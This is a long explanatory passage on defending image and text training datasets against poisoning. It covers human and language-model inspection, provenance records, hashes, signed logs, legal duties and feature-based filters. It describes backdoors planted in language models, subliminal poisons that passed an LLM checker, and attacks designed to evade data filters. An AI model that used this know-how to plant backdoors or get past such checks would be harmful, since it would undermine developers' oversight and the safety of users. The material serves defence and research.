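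The poisoned share in the running example is 0.1%, compared with 20% in the five-choice tests. A value of d measured in those tests is therefore probably too high for routine work, even with the same people and poisons.

### How to get more out of an inspection

Label inspection is still worth doing because it finds wrong labels, obvious triggers and strange text, including the gibberish documents that planted a backdoor in large language models. An attacker who expects inspection has to give up the simplest methods. The assembler can improve inspection by asking checkers to report anything unusual about an example, as well as wrong labels, and by showing them each source's examples together.

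Checkers can also compare an example with its original. Zhou and colleagues showed the radiologists 100 genuine mammograms, each beside its altered version and an image of the difference, then tested them on new images without originals. Two radiologists improved, from 51% to 65% and from 35% to 51%. Two hardly changed, and the least experienced one fell from 44% to 27%. The one who reached 65% also became worse at recognising genuine images, falling from 65% to 49%.

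That experiment tested whether practice with originals helps people judge images without them. If the assembler has the original of an image, software can subtract one from the other and reveal even a shift of 2, which is too small for anyone to see. Resizing and compression also change pixels, so a difference doesn't prove tampering. A contributor who alters its own photographs can withhold the originals or supply altered ones, so the comparison works best when the original comes from someone else.

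The most direct way to measure d is to plant test poisons. The assembler makes some poisons, mixes them into the sample, counts how many the checkers report, and removes them all before training. If checkers find one of 50, the best estimate of d is 2%, but the true value could be from under 0.1% to about 11%. If they find none of 50, d could still be several per cent.

Airports use a similar method, with X-ray systems that insert pictures of weapons into images of real luggage, reveal the insertions to the screener afterwards, and track each person's score. Planted targets may also improve the search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T on only 10% of screens. When the researchers added 50 screens with known targets and feedback, in one block or spread throughout, the students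 found more of the rare Ts without raising more false alarms.

The benefit depended on how similar the targets were to the planted ones. When students searched for both T and O, they improved mainly on the letter that the researchers had planted more often. Planting images with a bright square in the corner may therefore help checkers find bright squares but not faint changes. Known cases also aren't always the best use of a checker's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

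### Language models as checkers

A language model can check every example in a dataset, including poisoned ones that a manual sample might miss, but it may still fail to recognise them as poisoned.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested this with a poison related to subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love a chosen subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and to give brief answers to about 52,000 everyday requests. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject. The remaining answers looked harmless. For example, when asked to explain what an API is, the model answered "A software intermediary."

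The researchers used GPT-5.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the checker. It caught every poison in an older dataset where the trigger was an odd made-up word. It flagged 0.1% to 1.2% of the new poisons when it was told nothing about the attack, and 1.4% to 5.8% when the researchers told it the subject and exactly how the attack worked. One answer it removed from the pro-British set was a list of things people forget to buy for a party, "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." "Bin liners" is a British expression, so this was a real clue, but most of the answers contained nothing so obvious.

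Removing the flagged answers hardly helped. GPT-4.1 models trained on the rest named Catholicism as their favourite religion 66% of the time, compared with 64% when the researchers removed a random tenth of the data instead.

The detection rates were low partly because Draganov and colleagues had already used GPT-5.1-mini to discard any answer in which it detected the subject, so the same model was unlikely to find much afterwards. A real attacker could filter answers the same way. The datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers, and the effect depended on the poisoned share, so a contributor who supplied only a small part of the data would probably achieve much less. The researchers thought the answers looked harmless but did not formally test whether other people agreed.

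Without knowledge of the attack, the checker also flagged 7.8% of a clean version of the dataset. In a text collection with 100 poisons among 100,000 examples, these rates would produce about 7,800 false alarms and catch, at best, roughly one poison.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) used a model to judge whole datasets instead of single examples. Claude Sonnet 4 audited eight harmful fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones, 20 times each, and gave every job a risk score. The harmful datasets had all passed ordinary content filters. The researchers set the threshold so that at most one of the 100 audits of harmless jobs raised a false alarm.

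| What the auditing model could use | Harmful jobs detected |
|---|---|
| Single training examples | 23.1% |
| Examples, and questions to the model before and after training | 20.3% |
| The same, plus summaries of the whole dataset | 43.7% |
| All tools, including tests adapted to the suspected attack | 56.2% |

Giving the auditor summaries of the whole dataset more than doubled its detection rate, which suggests that it had often missed the harmful examples because it read too few. In one of the harmful datasets, only 1% of the examples were harmful, so an auditor who reads 20 examples has an 18% chance of seeing at least one harmful one. The best detection rate, achieved with all the tools, fell from 56.2% to 6.2% when the researchers allowed no false alarms.

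Newer models may be better checkers than the ones in these two studies. The assembler can test them with planted poisons, just as it would test human checkers. Keeping the choice of model and its instructions secret also helps, because an attacker who can use the same checker can discard every poison it flags.

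## Record and verify where each example came from

An assembler who cannot recognise a poisoned picture can still find out who supplied it, when it arrived, and whether anyone has changed it since. This requires a provenance record for each example, because the source register only describes each contributor as a whole. The assembler has to start these records before merging the sources.

### What a usable record contains

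This invented record describes one of the 4,000 images that vendor B bought from vendor A in the running example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Example number | 34,217 |
| Supplier | Vendor B |
| Earlier supplier | Vendor A, catalogue number 8841 |
| Collected | 14 March 2026, by a freelancer working for vendor A |
| Delivered | 2 June 2026 |
| Licence | Commercial, allows model training |
| Hash on delivery | 7be1…90c4 |
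| Label | "Parrot", proposed by vendor A, confirmed by checker 17 on 9 June 2026 |
| Later change | Shrunk to 256 × 256 pixels on 12 June 2026 by the assembler's script, version 1.3 |
| Hash after the change | e25a…1f6d |

If vendor A turns out to have tampered with its pictures, the "earlier supplier" field lets the assembler find all 14,000 of them. Without that field, the assembler would remove the 10,000 that vendor A supplied directly and keep the 4,000 that came through vendor B. The label and change fields likewise let the assembler find the examples handled by a careless checker or a faulty script.

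The assembler can confirm some of these entries, such as the delivery date, the hashes and its own changes. It has to take the collection date, the freelancer's identity and often the licence on trust, so the record should show who vouched for each entry.

### Hashes detect later changes

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact contents of a file. The usual method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different result. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. No one knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

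When a publisher adds a link to a list of images, it computes a hash of the picture and includes it with the link. Anyone who later downloads the picture computes its hash again and discards the picture if the two hashes differ. This keeps out pictures swapped in by someone who buys a lapsed domain. A hash added years later doesn't protect against earlier swaps.

The check also works only if people run it. Two older collections of celebrity photographs, PubFig and FaceScrub, had included hashes from the start. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each collection and found only one per collection that compared the hashes. For PubFig, the comparison required running a separate program.

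Hash checks also reject many harmless pictures, because resizing, cropping or saving a picture in another format changes its hash. Carlini and colleagues measured this with Conceptual Captions, for which they had the original files from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A strict check would therefore have discarded 62% of the pictures still available. The team had searched the same collection for malicious swaps and found none, so most of the 1.8 million changed files were probably harmless. If the same proportions held for the 10,000 links in the running example, about 3,300 pictures would pass the check.

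A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, would keep more of them. But Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match the original's hash. Many clean-label poisons might match without that effort, since their pixels differ from the original by only a few brightness levels.

Reviewing the pictures that changed is a better way to keep the harmless ones. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises publishers to download the files on their own lists again from time to time, then remove each changed file or flag it for review.

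A matching hash proves that a file is unchanged, but not that it was free of tampering when first supplied. The 100 altered pictures in the running example will match their hashes at every later check.

### Signed manifests show who supplied a file

Hashes are no use if an attacker can replace the list of hashes along with the pictures. A contributor can guard against this by putting the hashes of all its files into one list, called a manifest, and signing it with a secret key that only the contributor has. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this list. For 10,000 images, the hashes take 320 kilobytes, and one signature covers them all.

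The assembler verifies the signature when the delivery arrives, then computes the hash of every file and compares it with the one in the manifest. These checks detect pictures altered in transit and files sent by someone else in the contributor's name. The signature is also evidence if the contributor later denies having supplied a picture.

NSA and its partners also recommend that each person who revises the data after delivery sign the new version. They advise checking the database's certificate at the start of every training run. If the check fails, the assembler should stop training and audit the whole database for changes.

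A signature can't reveal tampering that happened before the contributor signed. If intruders like those at Mercor altered training files before the vendor signed them, the vendor would unknowingly sign poisoned files. A dishonest contributor can knowingly sign data it has poisoned, and its signature is as valid as any other. Someone who steals a contributor's secret key can sign anything in its name.

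### Delayed and random snapshots leave time for corrections

Hashes and signatures don't help against a bad wiki edit that editors undo soon after the site makes its copy. The bad edit was already in the copy when it was hashed, so the copy matches its hash. The solution is to make the attacker keep the edit in place for longer.

The wiki's operators can copy the articles in random order, so that nobody knows when a given article's turn will come. If editors take an average time Δ to undo a bad edit and the copying lasts T hours, the share of articles protected from a single bad edit made at a random time is about

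1 − Δ/T

On the English Wikipedia, Δ is about 2.5 hours. If the copying took 24 hours, about 90% of articles would be protected. Carlini and colleagues warn that the protection is weaker if the attacker uses many accounts to restore the edit each time someone removes it.

The operators can also delay releasing the finished copy and apply any corrections made in the meantime. Editors would catch about half of the bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day. The operators should accept corrections during the delay only from trusted moderators, because an attacker could otherwise use that time to delete good text.

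An assembler can do something similar without the wiki's help. Wikipedia publishes a list of every edit with its exact time, so the assembler can wait a few weeks after downloading a copy, look up which edits people have since undone, and leave out the affected articles.

All of this depends on somebody noticing the edit, and rarely visited articles and small language editions have fewer editors who might. Carlini and colleagues also mention changes that look valid to a person and affect only the model. An uploaded parrot photograph with pixels shifted by 2 would be one example, and editors would not spot it however long the delay.

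Ordinary web pages have no moderators and no trusted earlier copy to compare with, so Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the same pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites. But the rule would discard most rare pictures, and someone who already runs many websites, as the Pravda network does, could easily satisfy it. The NSA and its partners recommend that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data avoid it for now.

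### Append-only logs expose secret additions

The people with the best opportunity to poison a dataset may work for the assembler. An employee could add files just before training and edit the records to match. An append-only log makes this hard to hide. Each new entry includes the hash of everything before it:

h_t = H(h_{t−1} ∘ entry_t)

Here ∘ joins two pieces of text. If someone changes entry 500, h₅₀₀ and every later hash change too. The log's operator could recompute all of these hashes, so the operator should regularly send the latest one to outsiders, such as the ten contributors. Any recipient could then prove that somebody had rewritten the log.

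The log for a published dataset can be public. Carlini and colleagues compare this to certificate transparency, in which public logs record the security certificates issued to websites. If every address, caption and hash is in a public log, a publisher can't secretly send one customer a different version.

The log should cover everything that enters training, including text that other models generate along the way. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note about hidden loyalties that someone might plant in a future AI system, treats such tamper-proof tracking as the best long-term arrangement. With it, a company could filter the data before training and guide its tests of the finished model. The note suggests, without giving evidence, that the leading AI companies may currently rely on tests of the finished model alone.

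A provenance log doesn't keep out poisoned examples that arrive in the normal way, since each of the 100 altered pictures would have a correct entry. The log also can't reveal an added file if the training code can read files that aren't logged.

### Which check suits which contributor

The ten contributors in the running example can't all provide the same evidence. This table gives the most useful check for each kind.

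| Source | Most useful check | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| University laboratory, museum, vendors, photo-sharing site | Manifest signed before delivery | Pictures altered before signing |
| Volunteer app | Log of which account uploaded each picture | Altered uploads, one person with many accounts |
| List of image links | Hashes published with the list | Pictures altered before listing |
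| Public wiki | Delay, then removal of undone edits | Changes that no editor notices |
| Web crawl | Agreement between independent sites | One party that controls many sites |
| Image generator | Log of the model version and each request | Poison in the generator's own training data |

The attacker in the running example could be any of the ten, and its pictures would pass the check in its row.

### Content credentials, dataset cards and bills of materials

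Provenance information is more useful if it travels with the data in a standard form. Content credentials, based on the C2PA standard, do this for a single picture or video by attaching signed metadata that can show its origin, any edits, and the tools used. The NSA and its partners recommend them, but quote a warning that the metadata alone doesn't show whether the content is "true".

Some cameras sign a photograph when they take it, and changing any pixel afterwards breaks the signature. These credentials could hinder the attacker in the running example, but only if the assembler rejected every photograph without an intact camera signature. That rule would exclude the 100 altered files, but also every honestly cropped picture and most of the world's photographs, which have no credentials. If the assembler accepts edited or unsigned files as well, the attacker can remove the credentials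 or sign the altered picture as its own work.

A dataset card, or datasheet, usually explains in a page or more what a whole dataset is for, how its makers collected and labelled it, and what its known faults are. A dataset bill of materials is a machine-readable list of each component's name, version, supplier, licence and hash. SPDX and CycloneDX, two formats that companies already use to list software components, can also describe datasets. A bill of materials is particularly useful when one source is itself a mixture, like the Nemotron datasets.

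Many public datasets lack basic information. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who traced more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023, found that popular hosting sites gave no licence for about 70% of them and often gave the wrong one for the rest. A missing licence isn't a sign of poisoning, but an assembler who copies provenance from a hosting page will probably copy errors and gaps too, and the page may leave out some suppliers.

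### Proving which data a model was trained on

Someone who buys a finished model, or hires a firm to train one, has only the trainer's word for what data went in. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way for an outside verifier to check. The verifier could repeat the whole training run, but that would cost as much as the original. Small hardware differences would also prevent the weights from matching exactly. The new tests that Choi and colleagues designed add about 1.3% to the cost of training, plus the cost of repeating any part that looks suspicious. The procedure has four steps:

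1. Before training, the trainer computes a number s from the hashes of all the examples d₁ to d_a and a random number r: s = H(H(d₁) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ r). This number determines the model's starting weights and the order of the examples.
2. During training, the trainer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. It later gives the verifier all the checkpoints, the data and the code.
3. The verifier picks 1% of the examples and tests which checkpoints remember them.
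4. The verifier retrains the model between any two checkpoints that look suspicious and compares the resulting weights.

The first step stops a dishonest trainer from inventing an innocent dataset afterwards. Changing a single bit of one example changes s, which produces a completely different order that would no longer match the checkpoints.

The third step depends on a short-lived kind of memory. For an example d and a checkpoint with weights W, Choi and colleagues define

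M(d, W) = average loss on unused examples − loss on d

On average, M peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, then slowly falls. If the trainer made up a checkpoint, this peak is missing.

The verifier can also estimate an upper limit on how much of the declared data the trainer skipped. It measures how much M rose for each example between two checkpoints and finds the level that only 10% of the unused examples fall below. About 10% of any skipped examples should also fall below that level, and examples the model trained on should do so less often. If 2% of the declared examples fall below it, the trainer skipped at most 2/10, or 20%, of them, because a larger skipped share would alone push the figure above 2%.

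Choi and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint saved every 490 million tokens. They also checked the memory effect on published checkpoints of the Pythia models. The tests detected false records made by joining two training runs and by calculating checkpoints instead of training them.

Secret additions are harder to find, because the verifier can't test whether the model memorized examples that the verifier doesn't have. A large addition moves the weights unusually far between two checkpoints, so the verifier knows where to retrain. The smallest addition tested was 5% of the data between two checkpoints, or about 25 million tokens. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' smallest model contained only about 420,000 tokens. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method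 misses small additions and can't yet detect a planted backdoor.

The verifier also needs access to the trainer's confidential data, weights and code, and hardware that can repeat parts of the run. Choi and colleagues suggest using a secure computer cluster that both sides trust. Their experiments covered only language models, and image models may need different tests because they are usually trained on the same examples many times.

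The method works when new data arrives in large batches, but not for reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts produce the data during training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) repeats this limit and lists the related problem of proving that a model was not trained on a particular dataset as unsolved.

Even a perfect proof would show only that the model was trained on the declared data, which in the running example includes the 100 altered pictures.

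### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of the training data. Most of these companies must also document what kinds of data they used and where it came from.

Articles 10, 11 and 15 require the other group, developers of high-risk systems, to document their data and protect it against poisoning. High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, such as biometric identification, and AI components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A classifier for animal photographs would probably fall under neither set of rules.

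The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

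The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires developers to manage their training data in a way that suits the system's purpose. This management must cover how they collected the data, where it came from, and how they labelled and cleaned it. The datasets must also be free of errors "to the best extent possible". Article 10 doesn't mention hashes, signatures or a record for each example.

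Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of the training dataset, but only "where appropriate", according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Under the July 2026 changes, a system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

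Developers of high-risk systems also have to prepare technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, this must include, where relevant, datasheets that give a general description of the training datasets and explain their provenance, selection and labelling. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports, but Annex IV does not require this for the data. Small and medium-sized firms will be able to use a simplified form. aai-institute's *Data documentation* notes that the same dataset documentation can help a developer meet the requirements of several articles.

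The ten-row register from the running example, with a page of explanation, might meet most of the documentation duty. A record for each example would exceed the text's requirements.

### What US agencies advise

The American documents are voluntary. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on 22 May 2025 in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) and encouraged defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The guidance is much more specific than the AI Act and covers hashes, signatures, snapshots and logs.

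Two pieces of advice from NSA and its partners offer less protection than they seem to. They suggest that customers require a formal certificate that a dataset contains no known compromised data, but a vendor could honestly sign one if it had never noticed the clean-label poisons in its data. They also suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber a few poisons. Souly and colleagues later found that extra clean data did not prevent backdoors in language models.

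*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. NIST presents it as voluntary guidance that gives developers and security specialists a common vocabulary for attacks, including poisoning, and for defences against them. Someone assembling a dataset can use its terms in a contract with a vendor so that both sides mean the same thing by "poisoning".

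### Costs, privacy and small contributors

These checks would not normally keep out the 100 altered pictures in the running example, but they would block several other attackers, such as people who buy lapsed domains or break into the assembler's server. If the assembler later suspected one contributor, the records would show which 10,000 pictures to remove. The records also make it possible to compare contributors during training. According to a theorem, that protection is lost once the sources are merged.

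The most useful fields are also the easiest to record and store. The hashes of 100,000 images take up 3.2 megabytes, and those of the 400 million images in LAION-400M would take up about 13 gigabytes. Recording the source takes almost no effort if the assembler does it when the images arrive, but it may be impossible after the sources are merged. Tracing earlier suppliers takes more work, because somebody has to ask each vendor where its images came from and follow up the answers. This makes most sense for the sources that supply the largest shares of the dataset.

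Detailed records can expose the people in them. A record may show which freelancer took a photograph or which labeller made a mistake, and a picture file often contains the location where the picture was taken. The assembler can use codes such as "checker 17" in place of names and keep the list of names in a separate file that only a few people can open.

Append-only logs also make it hard to comply with EU data protection law, which often gives people the right to have their personal data erased. A practical compromise is to keep personal details in an ordinary database and put only their hash in the log. The assembler should add a long random number to the details before hashing them, because otherwise someone could guess a name, hash it and see whether it matches. When a person asks for erasure, the assembler deletes the details and the random number, and the rest of the log stays valid.

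A contributor may also want to prove that one picture was in its delivery without revealing the others. It can do this by hashing the pictures in pairs, then hashing the resulting hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. Choi and colleagues suggest this structure, called a Merkle tree, for showing a verifier only part of a dataset. 17 hashes are enough to prove that a picture belongs to a set of 100,000.

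Signing is easy for a large vendor, but a small museum may have nobody who can manage a secret key, and most volunteers will not sign their data. If the assembler rejected all unsigned data, it could lose these contributors and depend more on the rest. If only six of the ten remained, each would supply a sixth of the dataset instead of a tenth, so one dishonest contributor could do more harm.

The assembler can do this work for a small contributor, such as a museum, by computing the hashes when the files arrive, signing the manifest itself, and sending the contributor a copy to confirm. The contributor then only has to answer an email. The hashes don't prove who took the pictures, but they make later changes to the files detectable.

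## Test the examples for signs of tampering

A provenance record shows who supplied a picture, but not whether the supplier altered it first. The features a network computes from the picture may reveal any alteration. A feature-collision poison works because the network computes similar features for an altered parrot picture and for pictures of dogs. Software can search for parrot pictures with dog-like features, even if their pixels look normal.

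The following tests run every training example through a network and flag the ones whose features seem out of place. A good test flags a large share of the poisoned examples (its detection rate) and a small share of the clean ones (its false-alarm rate).

### Nearest-neighbour checks

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) compares each image's label with the labels of the k images that have the most similar features. If the image's own label isn't the most common one among them, the software removes the image. For example, it removes a parrot image that has been altered to have features like a dog's, because the images most similar to it are labelled "dog".

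Poisoned examples can also be each other's neighbours, which can make their shared label the majority. If an attacker places 50 altered parrot images around one dog image, each has 49 neighbours labelled "parrot". The poisons can't form a majority once k is more than twice their number. The assembler doesn't know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to between one and two times the size of the largest class, which is 10,000 to 20,000 in the running example with ten equal classes.

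On CIFAR-10, the check found 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and removed 0.6% of the clean images. It also found all 510 poisons from the attack that surrounds the target, but removed 4.3% of the clean images in a fine-tuning set of about 500. A simpler filter, which removes the images farthest from their class average, found only half of the feature-collision poisons.

The check assumes that the poisons lie among examples of the target's class and that those examples outnumber them. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) found that most poisons passed the check when they outnumbered the target's class. In its tests, stopping the attack completely required discarding more than 70 examples, 45 of them clean. Small classes are vulnerable for the same reason, so Peri and colleagues suggest duplicating images in the smaller classes until all classes are the same size.

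### Activation clustering

A backdoor attacker gives many images the same trigger, so the poisons may form a group of their own. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for that group in four steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Record each image's activations just before the final layer, and reduce them to ten numbers.
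3. Split each class into two clusters of similar images.
4. Decide whether either cluster consists of poisons.

The network classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit because of the sticker, and a real speed-limit sign because of its digits. Step 3 should separate the two kinds of image by this difference. The software also splits clean classes in two, so step 4 needs a rule for telling them from poisoned ones.

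One rule compares the sizes of the two clusters: clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while classes with 15% poison usually split 85/15. Another uses the silhouette score, which measures how clearly the clusters separate. Clean classes scored up to 0.11 and poisoned ones from 0.09 to 0.33, so the ranges overlap slightly. The most reliable rule, but also the slowest, was to retrain the model without the suspect cluster and check how the new model classifies that cluster. The new model recognises the stop signs with stickers as stop signs.

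Chen and colleagues detected nearly every poison, with almost no false alarms, in handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. But these poisons were all mislabelled and made up at least 10% of their class. If the attacker in the running example put all 100 poisons in one class, they would make up 1% of it. The retrained model might also still classify a correctly labelled bird with a faint trigger as a bird, and the test would then miss it.

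Later results were less encouraging. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that many clean sets had higher silhouette scores than sets containing backdoor examples. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clean and poisoned features separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel. *SAGE* reports tests of activation clustering against four clean-label backdoors. The defence cut the success rate of one from 91% to 4% but left the other three at 89% to 94%.

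### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also examine one class at a time. They find the direction in feature space along which its images vary most, and score each image by how far it lies from the class average in that direction:

score_i = ((r_i − r̄) · v)²

Here r_i is the image's feature vector, r̄ is the class average, and v is the direction, written as a vector of length 1. If a group of poisoned images lies far from the clean ones, the class spreads out most along the line between the two groups, so v points along that line and the poisoned images get the highest scores.

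Suppose a class has five clean images and one poison, and the network has only two features. The poison is at (7, 7), the average of all six images is (3, 3), and the images vary most along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The poison differs from the average by (4, 4), so its score is (8/√2)² = 32.

| Image | Features | Score, poison at (7, 7) | Score, poison at (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 3) | 2 | 2 |
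| Clean | (3, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Clean | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Clean | (1, 4) | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Clean | (4, 1) | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Poison | (7, 7) or (4, 4) | 32 | 0 |

In the last column, the attacker moves the poison to (4, 4). The average becomes (2.5, 2.5), and the direction of greatest variation is now v = (1, −1)/√2, which comes from differences among the clean images. The poison scores 0, and a filter that removes the highest-scoring images would discard two clean ones.

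Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if

(distance between their averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group. At 10% poison the distance must be about 8σ, and at 1% about 24σ. The test may work at shorter distances, but a few poisons are harder to find than many.

In the experiments, 250 or 500 poisons, each a mislabelled image with a small mark, targeted one CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images. The filter usually removed all or nearly all of them. In the worst reported case it missed 57 of 250, but the backdoor's success rate still fell from 74% to 2%. The filter always produces false alarms because it removes 1.5 times the highest number of poisons the defender expects from every class. If that number is 250, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, and at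 least 3,500 of them are clean.

The test can miss poisoned images whose labels are correct. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) applied it to a class of 800 images that included 100 of these clean-label poisons. Although the researchers told the software which class to examine and had it flag 135 images, it found none of the poisons for most pairs of classes and about half of them for one pair.

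### SAGE and its 22 verified examples

These tests all look for poisons without using a confirmed example. The 2026 method *SAGE* assumes that the defender has two confirmed poisons and two verified clean images from each of ten classes. It compares every other image with these 22.

The features come from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a separate photo collection, so the poisons can't influence them. The estimated probability that image i is a poison is a weighted vote:

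p_i = Σ_j exp(τ · s_ij) · g_j / Σ_j exp(τ · s_ij)

Here s_ij is the cosine similarity between image i and verified example j, g_j is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and τ determines how much more the closest examples count. The software removes the image if p_i is at least 0.5. If τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both verified poisons and 0.6 to all 20 verified clean images, each poison counts about 20 times as much as a clean image. Then p_i is 40/(40 + 20), or about 0.67, so the software removes the image.

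The researchers tested three clean-label attacks without triggers: feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. Each attack altered 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. The table shows the results for a change limit of 16, with Deep k-NN and EPIC for comparison. EPIC, from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), drops examples during training if their gradients are unlike the others'.

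| Attack | SAGE: poisons found / images removed | Deep k-NN: found / removed | EPIC: found / removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 497 / 769 | 85 / 273 | 454 / 9,190 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 496 / 832 | 176 / 363 | 481 / 9,237 |
| Gradient matching | 480 / 897 | 39 / 225 | 60 / 20,174 |

Across all the change limits tested, the new method found at least 96% of the poisons on average and removed roughly 0.5% to 1% of the clean images. Attack success fell to at most 5%, or one success in 20 trials.

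The drop in attack success may not be due to the filters alone. With a change limit of 8, Deep k-NN removed only 19 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10%. The model's accuracy also fell by five percentage points, although the filter removed just 205 images. This suggests that the researchers trained the filtered and unfiltered models differently, so the number of poisons removed is a safer measure of the filters than the drop in attack success.

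Results were weaker on TinyImageNet. The method found 126 of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons, removed 61 clean images, and reduced attack success from 30% to 10%. The four clean-label backdoors still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time.

Two verified poisons were enough when the clean examples came evenly from all classes. When they were chosen at random, the method needed about five and removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with roughly 200 in the same test with balanced examples.

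Finding even two poisons may be difficult, since *SAGE* cites a test in which professional annotators missed over 86% of such poisons. An assembler could make its own poisons, but these would help only if their features resembled those of the attacker's poisons. The researchers instead used verified poisons from the same attack they were trying to detect. An attacker could also make its poisons less alike, probably making them less effective, but the researchers did not test this.

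### A 2024 defence that needs no verified examples

*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) proposes a filter for teams that fine-tune a pretrained network on images that may include poisons. The filter uses batch normalisation layers, which many networks contain and which rescale the activations. For each image, it records the mean and variance of the activations at all of these layers and compares them with the average values for each class. If the closest class isn't the image's label, the filter removes the image.

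This method resembles the nearest-neighbour check, but it examines many layers of the network. De Gaspari and colleagues argue that a successful poison has to move towards the target's class throughout the network, even if the attack, like gradient matching, isn't designed to produce similar features in the last layer.

The researchers tested fine-tuning sets of 500 images, 14% of them poisoned, and counted only attacks that always succeeded without a defence. Their filter cut the success rate to 3.67% on average and hardly affected accuracy. With the nearest-neighbour check, the success rate was 8% for feature collision, 66% for Bullseye Polytope and 48% for gradient matching. This check was at a disadvantage in this test because the 70 poisons outnumbered the 50 images in the target's class. With spectral signatures, the rates for the same three attacks were 3%, 55% and 66%. EPIC stopped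 every attack in a smaller comparison, but accuracy fell from 89% to at most 74%.

This defence is easier to use than the one in *SAGE* because it doesn't need any examples already confirmed as poisoned. But it works only with a pretrained network, while the *SAGE* defence also did well when the model was trained from random weights. Nobody has compared the two on the same data.

### Attackers who expect a filter

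Filters often stop poisoning attacks that weren't designed to evade them. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) confirmed this for the earlier attacks they tried, then designed three attacks to evade filters. In their tests, the attacker added 3% poison to the training data, and the defender used one of five filters, each removing the most unusual 5% of each class.

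The filters failed. The error rate of a spam classifier rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. The attackers used two main techniques:

- They placed poisons close together. A filter that looks for examples far from their nearest neighbours then finds nothing unusual, because each poison has other poisons beside it.
- They searched for the most harmful poisons within the filter's limits, such as a maximum distance from the class average. A few poisons barely move that average, so the attacker can predict the limit.

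Koh and colleagues also proved that, for two common types of simple classifier and a fixed filter that meets certain conditions, an attacker can do as much damage by placing all the poisoned examples at just two points as by spreading them out.

The attacker in these experiments had advantages over the one in the running example because it knew the training and test data, could choose labels, and attacked simple linear classifiers. But it aimed to do general damage, which is harder with few poisoned examples than causing one wrong answer. When the defender trained the classifier differently than the attacker expected, the attacks also worked less well against one filter, which removes examples that a trained model fits badly.

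Filters for text face the same problem. Draganov and colleagues (2026) found fine-tuning text whose effect survived every data-level defence they tried.

### When a trigger is an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. The trained model tended to classify other animals and objects with hats as cats. A photograph of a cat in a hat is plausible, so it isn't clear why a filter should remove it.

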